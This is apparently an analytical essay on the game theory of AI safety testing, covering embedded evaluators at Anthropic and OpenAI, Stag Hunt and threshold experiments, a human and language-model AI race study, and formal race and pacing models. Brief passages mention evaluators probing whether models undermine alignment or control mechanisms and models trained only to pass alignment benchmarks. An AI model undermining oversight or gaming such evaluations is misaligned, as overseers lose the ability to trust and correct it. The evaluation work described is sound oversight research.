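In late 2026 two leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" to its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

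The earlier terms gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it made no redactions.

The first results under the new arrangement appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

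METR was also able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme gives separate tasks to four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 16). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

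According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to align or control them. Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

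Of the evaluations discussed here, Transluce's comes closest to checking whether a developer tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations and many transcripts of earlier test runs. They can request more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

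NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the programme's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

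### What a rival can learn

Neither programme makes a company's cost type public. Evaluators inside the company may estimate parts of it, but Anthropic says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as information about computing and training. Companies want to keep such details from their competitors, but in the testing game competitors are the ones who need to know the cost.

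The programmes reveal more about actions. If Transluce reports that OpenAI's evaluations are thorough, a rival will know that the company has tested those models. METR's reviews give outsiders some evidence of how seriously Anthropic assesses its risks. The evidence is incomplete because neither programme commits the evaluators to certifying every test a company runs before every release.

In the testing game, a visible action rules out joint skipping because the rival sees it before choosing. Transluce's pilot, however, will produce public findings only about released models, too late to influence a rival's decision about a competing model launched at the same time. The findings can still affect what the rival expects for the next generation, much as developers that adapt to each other learn from past choices. But a developer that tested its last model may skip testing the next one if its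 costs have risen.

Accepting evaluators can also work as a costly signal, and how well it works depends on what they may publish. An insincere developer would find it risky to admit METR on Anthropic's terms, because METR can publish unfavourable conclusions. A company can more easily hide skipped tests if it controls which models and documents evaluators see. The evaluators' right to report refusals partly makes up for this. Readers can draw conclusions from a reported refusal, as a rival does when a developer that could prove a low cost stays silent. They can infer less when the company has other plausible reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets.

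It is also hard to verify that a test is good. Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those. In the testing game, Test is a single action that an auditor can recognise. In practice, a company could run many weak tests and pass an inspection that only checks whether it tested.

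METR will work with both companies. Although the published terms don't mention it, an evaluator that knew both developers' costs could announce only whether both were below 6. With costs on [0, 6.5], this would make joint testing possible in 85 percent of pairs, as many as if both costs were public, without revealing either figure. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator could help when committed types are not rare. In this game a mediator could help, but only if it could verify the costs, because a committed skipper would claim a low cost to make its rival test.

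## What experiments show

The model so far assumes that developers know the prior, work out their best replies and trust each other to do the same. Experimenters have studied what people actually do by having them play Stag Hunts and related games for small sums of money.

### Stag Hunts with known payoffs

A developer with a known cost of 2 can tolerate up to a 40 percent chance that the other skips. In the testing game, this maximum tolerable chance equals (A − c)/S. Experimenters call it the size of the basin of attraction of Stag. Test is risk-dominant when the maximum tolerable chance exceeds one half.

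Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, analysed eight earlier experiments and ran a new one. The earlier experiments, described more fully in the working paper (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), had 970 subjects, who changed partners and could not talk. In some of these games, the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, as Skip does in the testing game. By the eighth round of those games, 13 percent of subjects chose Stag when the basin was 0.2, just over half when it was 0.25 or 0.31, and 90 percent when it was 0.5. The running example has a basin of 0.4, so this evidence suggests that most people facing it would test, even though Skip is risk-dominant.

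The new experiment's results suggest the opposite. Seventy students at Brown University saw 16 Stag Hunts on one screen and played all of them in each of 15 rounds, never paired with the same person twice. The table lists seven of the games and, for each, the cost of testing that would require the same confidence when A = 6 and L = 4.

| Confidence needed | Equivalent cost | Chose Stag, round 1 | Chose Stag, round 15 |
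|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 5.1 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 2.2 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.47 | 0.7 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.0 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.31 | −0.9 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.24 | −1.6 | 84% | 97% |

As students gained experience, their choices differed more between games. Almost all of them came to choose stag in the games where it needed little confidence, and almost none did in the riskiest game. In the game closest to the running example, only one student in five still chose stag at the end. The game at 0.80 doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because students who hunted the stag alone lost only 20 points there, compared with 50 in the game above it.

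The old and new experiments disagree about games like the running example. To find out why, Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play the game at 0.62 by itself, and the share choosing Stag rose to high levels with experience instead of falling. They suspected that playing 16 games at once was too complicated. But when they made the single game harder by offering five actions instead of two, students behaved much as they had with two. So the same payoffs can produce mostly cooperation or mostly caution, depending on what else people are deciding at the time.

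Groups with identical payoffs and instructions can also end up behaving very differently. In a game that required a confidence of 0.43, more than 90 percent chose Stag in one session and fewer than 20 percent did in another. This is not surprising in a game with two stable equilibria, and the average over sessions describes neither group. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the caution. When another 70 students earned chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money, a method designed to make people risk-neutral, they behaved much like the first 70.

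The payoffs were fixed in all these experiments, but in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) let more than 600 subjects improve their Stag Hunt. In each round, both members of a pair first decided whether to pay for an investment that permanently raised the reward for working together. They then saw each other's decisions and chose between the joint task and a safe individual one. Two developers that build up shared testing tools before deciding whether to test the next model would be in a similar position.

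Most pairs coordinated on the joint task but invested too little, and only 43 percent of pairings were fully efficient. Each investor bore the whole cost of an investment that also benefited the partner. Subjects invested more when each investment added more to the joint reward. Gill and colleagues also find evidence that investing signalled an intention to choose the joint task, which is how costly signals are supposed to work in the testing game. Pairs whose members had often chosen Stag in seven earlier games were more likely to reach full efficiency.

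### Where people put their thresholds

*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) reports the largest of the threshold experiments here, with 345 students in 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of 15, students chose between a safe payoff and a risky one, Y, which they received only if enough of the group took the risk. Y varied between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to take the risk. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each student saw a private signal of it that could be off by up to 10.

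Each round presented ten values of Y or ten signals in random order, so students could follow a threshold without being told to. About 92 percent of their strategies were consistent with a sensible threshold. About 11 of the 15 students in a group used such strategies in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four rounds of each session.

The thresholds were often not where theory puts them. The next table gives the value of Y above which the average student took the risk, so a lower threshold means more willingness to rely on others. (In the testing game, where the threshold is a cost, a higher one means this.)

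| Safe payoff | Players needed at Y = 50 | Theory, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the theory predicted students' choices well. With a safe payoff of 50, students took the risk at much lower values of Y than the theory predicts. When everyone could see Y, they took it at even lower values, close to 50, above which they earn more by all taking the risk than by all playing safe. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes these thresholds as deviating from the global-game solution towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. It also reports that changes in the payoffs moved behaviour in the direction the global-game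 solution predicts.

Public information did not make behaviour erratic in this experiment, even though it can give a game with correlated costs several equilibria. The range of Y in which the group sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed averaged 2.6 units with public information and 3.7 with private signals.

Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, found even more trust. In their two-player game, the safe action paid Q, while the risky action paid 500 if the partner also took it and 100 if not. This is the testing game on a different scale, where Q corresponds to the cost c that a developer saves by skipping the test. The risk-dominant threshold of 300 corresponds to a cost of 1, and the payoff-dominant threshold of 500 to a cost of 6. With private signals, individual thresholds ranged from 289 to 511, equivalent to costs of 0.7 to 6.3. Play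 approached payoff dominance whether the signals were private or public.

Van Huyck and colleagues warn that this result may owe more to peculiarities of their design than to payoff dominance as a principle. Subjects played for 100 rounds, received the average payoff from playing against everyone in their group, and learned how many had taken the risk, so they had good opportunities to discover that trusting others raised their payoffs. Subjects' comments afterwards suggest that many began with wishful thinking, and that groups with many cautious members at the start settled on lower thresholds.

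When players have different payoffs, people seem to use a simpler rule than the global game implies. In the earlier example of two developers that would lose 4 and 2 by testing alone, the global game brings both thresholds to about 1.56, but developers that assumed even odds of the other testing would use 1 and 2. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) compared the two kinds of prediction in games with unequal players and found that the best reply to uniform beliefs about the others predicted individual choices better.

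People's choice of information is also related to their willingness to take risks. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let subjects pay for more precise signals. Subjects who chose high precision set lower thresholds than theory predicts, and those who chose low precision set higher ones. The better-informed subjects' thresholds were also more stable.

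### Learning instead of elimination

Few subjects can have found their thresholds by eliminating strategies round by round. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reasoned through no more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs, and many of the eliminations in the testing game require more than that.

Players can use a threshold without many steps of reasoning, because it is the best reply even to others who choose at random. Many of the students said they took the risk when Y exceeded the safe payoff by 10 or 20, and adjusted that margin with experience. In the public sessions, their choices were close to those of someone who thinks each of the others will take the risk with probability two thirds. In the testing game, that belief gives a threshold of 2.67 instead of 1. Heinemann and colleagues got the two-thirds figure by fitting the data, so it needs to be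 tested on new data.

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, designed a game in which four steps of elimination rule out all cooperation. The cooperative action paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe action paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability, and each player got a rough private signal of X. Players with the two highest signals should choose the safe action whatever the others do. That should deter players with the next signal from cooperating, and so on down to the lowest signal, much as a few developers who always skip testing end all testing when costs range over [0, 6.5].

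The experiment had 11 sessions of 16 students, who each played 50 rounds with changing partners. Under these payoffs, students with private signals ended up choosing the safe action most of the time. Over all 50 rounds, they cooperated 5 percent of the time after the highest signal and 33 percent after the lowest. When both players knew X exactly, they cooperated 62 percent of the time at its lowest value, so private information discouraged cooperation.

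The students took a long time to get there, however. They soon stopped making choices that were bad whatever their partner did, but were slower to give up choices that were bad only because of what others had stopped doing. Cabrales and colleagues conclude from this and from the students' written comments that the students were responding to what they had seen others do rather than working through the argument.

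A second version of the game supports this reading. Its payoffs required the same confidence as before, but the better action's advantage was only 40 percent as large. In theory, the safe action is still the only equilibrium choice. Yet students cooperated 73 percent of the time after the lowest signal, and some sessions had not converged after 50 rounds. People who learn from experience correct mistakes faster when they lose more by them. If developers learn in this way, a collapse of testing should be slow when little money is at stake.

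### A race between two AI companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to this subject. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them, and told them they represented companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90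 percent, depending on the treatment.

In Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at the higher risk. In a treatment added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. Participants' choices among gambles in a separate task didn't predict how they played the race.

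Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after the opponent chose Safe, controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. This analysis was exploratory, and part of the association may arise because some pairs were less careful than others throughout. In another analysis, controlling for lasting differences between pairs cut the estimated effect by more than half, and the remaining effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

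The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result is significant in only one of the two full models. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point in the opposite direction.

### Why conditional strategies change the race

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no effect, which is strange because the increase changes the game a great deal. Suppose players can only be always safe or always unsafe. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so with a maximum risk of r the expected payoffs are as follows.

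| | Other always safe | Other always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − r) | 68(1 − r) |

Joint safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − r), so r must be above about 0.515. Joint unsafety is an equilibrium if 68(1 − r) is at least 5.4, so r must be below about 0.921. The race is a Stag Hunt between these values, which include both treatments that Domingos and Han first planned. At r = 0.6, a player needs to be 68 percent confident that the other will choose safety before choosing it too, while at r = 0.9, 3 percent is enough. Experiments on ordinary Stag Hunts suggest that safe play should have been far more common at r = 0.9.

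However, players in the race see each other's moves and can respond to them. If one player always plays safe, the other can choose Unsafe once, copy the safe player from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback with this strategy is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once such strategies are available.

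Domingos and Han add two conditional strategies to the game. Both copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, only strategies that start with Unsafe are in equilibrium, and two players who use them stay unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy starts with Safe and then copies. A player who uses it against an unsafe opponent falls half a step behind and gets no prize, but also faces no risk of a setback.

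Conditional strategies remove the two equilibria of the Stag Hunt but don't explain how participants played. If players used these strategies, play should switch from entirely unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent to entirely safe at 90 percent, but participants were unsafe slightly more than half the time in both treatments. Domingos and Han get closer to the data by adding a lot of random behaviour to their model. Participants had reason to attend to their opponent's last move, but few can have calculated what the maximum risk implied for a whole race.

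### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
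| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The average does not show most of the difference between people and models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records by the sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and humans produced all eleven. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's records followed three of them. Every Claude Opus 5 record followed one of two, both of which open with a safe move on each side. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its records matched none of the common patterns.

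The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for the humans, it was the opponent's previous move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk, which had made little difference to people. A rival therefore could not predict how a model would react to it just from how often the model played safe.

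The models may not have been reasoning about the game at all. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters and swapped the letters' meanings. They didn't test the larger models, which may follow the race much better. Even so, the larger models' choices are evidence about how those models respond to these prompts, and a poor substitute for evidence about companies.

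### An experiment on private testing costs

None of these experiments tests firms with private testing costs. In the experiments with private signals, each signal was about a payoff that all players shared, so players' payoffs were never independent. In the AI race experiment, everyone had the same known payoffs. The human subjects were mostly students and people recruited online, and none were deciding for a company.

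An experiment on the testing game itself would not be difficult. Subjects would play in pairs with A = 6 and L = 4, changing partners each round. Each would see ten possible costs in random order and choose Test or Skip for each cost, which would reveal a threshold without suggesting one. They would also estimate how likely their partner was to test. The computer would then pick one cost for each subject, and their choices at those costs would determine their points. Giving everyone fifteen extra points each round would prevent losses without changing which choice earns more on average. The main treatments would differ in how the costs are drawn.

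| Range of costs | Relation between the two costs | Predicted threshold | Predicted testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to 8 | independent | 1 | 50% |
| −5 to 9 | independent | −1.5 | 25% |
| −5 to 9 | nearly identical | 1 | 43% |
| 0 to 5 | independent | two stable equilibria | 0% or 100% |
| 0 to 6.5 | independent | none | 0% |

The second and third treatments differ only in how correlated the costs are. If subjects reach equilibrium, they will test much less when costs are independent. If they assume even odds that their partner will test, as Heinemann's results suggest they might, they will test 43 percent of the time in both treatments. Intermediate rates would show how many steps subjects reason, because someone who expects a partner to assume even odds tests 38 percent of the time, and one further step of reasoning lowers this to 34 percent.

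The last two treatments would show whether a few committed skippers can end testing. Groups would first play some rounds with costs from −5 to 4, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to test. Half would then switch to costs from 0 to 5, and the others to costs from 0 to 6.5. If subjects learn as they did in the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, testing should hold up in the groups with costs up to 5 and decline step by step in those with costs up to 6.5. Repeating the treatment with all payoffs multiplied by five would show whether higher stakes speed up the decline.

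Subjects in a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. If testing rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, ten groups of eight per treatment would be enough to tell a testing rate of 25 percent from one of 43 percent, a difference of more than three standard errors.

To learn about firms, experimenters would have to repeat this with people who make release decisions, working in teams as they do in their companies. Half of the teams could get neutral instructions, and the other half could get a description of AI safety testing. A manager who feels obliged to test gets a private benefit from testing that the experimenters didn't assign, and comparing the two groups would give some idea of how large that benefit is.

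## How well the game fits AI companies

An experimenter sets A, L and c, but an outsider studying a real developer has to infer them from what the company spends, earns and gives up, and can observe only part of this.

### What could be measured

The expense of safety work is the most visible part of c. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, it was moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. An outsider could estimate these people's salaries, but not the value of the research they would otherwise have done.

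L, the loss from testing alone, depends on how closely rivals follow. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore erase much of a company's lead. Someone with sales data could later estimate how many customers the company lost. The value of A is harder to estimate, because nobody has seen the same industry both with and without universal testing.

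Analysts don't have to separate the three numbers completely, because no payoff changes if A rises by one unit, L falls by one and every developer's c rises by one. With A = 7, L = 3 and c = 3, a developer still gets 4 if both test and −6 if it tests alone. It therefore makes no difference whether lost sales count as part of L or part of c. A developer's choice depends only on how confident it is that its rival will test and how confident it needs to be, which is (c + L)/(A + L).

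A company's share price doesn't reveal its c. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent after it announced the delay. If investors were reacting only to the delay, they expected it to raise the company's value. But the rise would then reflect their estimate of pS − L − c, which also depends on their guesses about rivals. One day's price change also isn't enough to isolate the effect of the delay, because the same announcement contained proposals for regulation, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

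Competition for staff may lower c. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top".

Suppose that in the testing game, a developer that tests takes recruits worth B from a rival that skips testing, and that neither gains any if both make the same choice. Testing then brings an extra B whatever the rival does, because it either attracts recruits or prevents their loss. This has the same effect as a subsidy of B per test, so with costs uniform on [0, 6.5], B must exceed 4 for joint testing to be the only equilibrium. Amodei calls such effects very strong but doesn't say how much they are worth.

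### A race or a Stag Hunt

Many people who write about AI describe a race in which developers gain an advantage by cutting safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins.

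In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) restate the result for two rivals that know each other's capabilities. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the rivals. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses safety of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1.

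Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and η is 0.9. The leader chooses a safety level of one third, so the chance of disaster is two thirds. Both sides would be better off with full safety, which would give the leader 1 and the laggard 0.1, instead of 0.33 and 0.03. But if the leader chose full safety, the laggard could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, raising its payoff from 0.1 to almost 0.7. The Stag Hunt doesn't include this temptation to exploit a careful rival.

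A newer model gives a similar result for companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

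The critical number of firms also matters for policy because it determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, and according to the university's summary, they may also improve safety when there are few firms. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, just as one firm's caution encourages others to be cautious in the testing game.

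The opposing view is that the race is a Stag Hunt for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely enough. Holding back corresponds to Test and racing to Skip. Suppose a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins with a safe model, −1 if it loses to a safe model, −9 if there is a catastrophe, and 0 if both developers hold back. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the winner's model causes a catastrophe with probability q.

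| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −1 − 8q |
| **Race** | 1 − 10q | −9q |

If the rival races, racing is always better, by 1 − q. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when q is below 10 percent. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when q is below 10 percent and a Stag Hunt when q is above it. This boundary depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The boundary is 50 percent if the two are equal in size, and 1 percent if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good.

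A developer needs a confidence of (1 − q)/9q in its rival to hold back.

| Chance of catastrophe | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's Dilemma | no confidence is enough |
| 15% | Stag Hunt | 63% |
| 20% | Stag Hunt | 44% |
| 30% | Stag Hunt | 26% |

So even if the race is a Stag Hunt, developers may need a lot of trust in each other to hold back together, and more if each thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a developer puts the risk from its own model at 20 percent and the risk from its rival's at 40 percent. If it holds back alone, the company it considers more dangerous goes ahead, so the confidence it needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 44 to 62 percent. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's position that everyone should slow down but that it won't stop alone.

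The assumption that only the winner's model can cause a catastrophe matters just as much. If both developers race and either model can cause one, independently and with the same probability q, staying in the race adds to the danger even when the rival is racing. With the payoffs above, holding back against a racing rival is then the better choice when q exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt only when q is between 10 and 11 percent. Below that range a developer does better by racing, and above it holding back is better whatever the rival does.

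Developers that race despite estimating a high risk must therefore disagree with some part of this calculation. They may think that the winner can contain the loser's model, that their own model is safer, or that a catastrophe is not nine times as bad as winning is good.

The two sides of the dispute may also be describing different developers. In the case where only the winner's model is dangerous, suppose each developer has a private estimate of q, which its rival considers equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. Neither developer would change its estimate if it learned the other's. A quarter of the possible types have estimates below 10 percent. For them the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they skip testing whatever the rival does. The rest are in a Stag Hunt, but they have to allow for the chance that their rival is one of those who will always skip.

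Each developer in this game holds back if its estimate of the risk is above a threshold, because a higher estimate makes holding back more attractive whatever the rival does. In one stable equilibrium, the threshold is 15 percent, and 62 percent of types are above it. In the other, everyone races. The tipping point between them is a 27 percent chance that the rival will hold back. To predict what companies will do, one would therefore need to know how their private estimates are distributed, not only the average.

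### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

These games treat restraint as a single decision, but companies can speed up or slow down in response to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' maximum.

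There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disasters, can rise as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means that once the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, both develop at speed g and stay on the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as bad as the actual, changing hazard does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, there are three cases.

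| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | yes | no |
| 0.5 to 1 | yes | yes |
| above 1 | no | yes |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by this amount, so racing is worthwhile for both if the hazard is below this cutoff. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth because its rival keeps advancing, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger.

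The middle case is a Stag Hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Joint pacing from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm and joint racing 0.34, in units of initial profit. But if its rival is determined to race, a firm with a small lead does slightly better by racing at once than by pacing until the rival catches up. The width of the middle range is (1 − g)β, which plays a similar role to S. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be zero and the two cutoffs would be the same.

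When the hazard is low, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so they correspond to two committed skippers and are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The public may still suffer, since the firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms gain less by running ahead of a threshold that moves almost as fast as they do. But faster safety research alone may not end racing, because if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

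Cooperation that would have been possible earlier can become impossible once capabilities are too advanced. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait. If both are already far above the safety threshold, waiting would take too long, so they keep racing.

### When capabilities are hidden

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a model becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival notices. The rival will race when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead.

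In the middle case, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same parameters and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits on the lag.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

The lags are in the model's own units of time, which nobody has matched to months. If the lag is longer than the limit, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each gains by secretly speeding up. Secrecy therefore makes the Stag Hunt much like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could help by shortening the lag.

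Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about openness. In their model, two states each choose a level of safety once, as in the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but the more advanced state doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. Each state's capability is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and private information is about this capability, whereas in the testing game it is about cost.

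When capabilities are private, each state has a single best level of safety for each level of capability. More capable states choose more safety because they are likely to win anyway. This resembles a threshold strategy, except that safety rises gradually with capability instead of jumping from Skip to Test. When capabilities are public, the choice of safety depends on the gap between the two states' capabilities.

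The effect is easiest to see when even the smallest lead decides the race. The next table shows the leader's safety level for this case, with enmity at 0.9 and the leader's capability at 1.

| Rival's capability | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The leader cuts safety drastically if it learns that its rival is close behind, but can be careful if it learns that the rival is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is on average less risky than private information, except when decisiveness is high. They also find that states are at least as safe if they don't even know their own capability.

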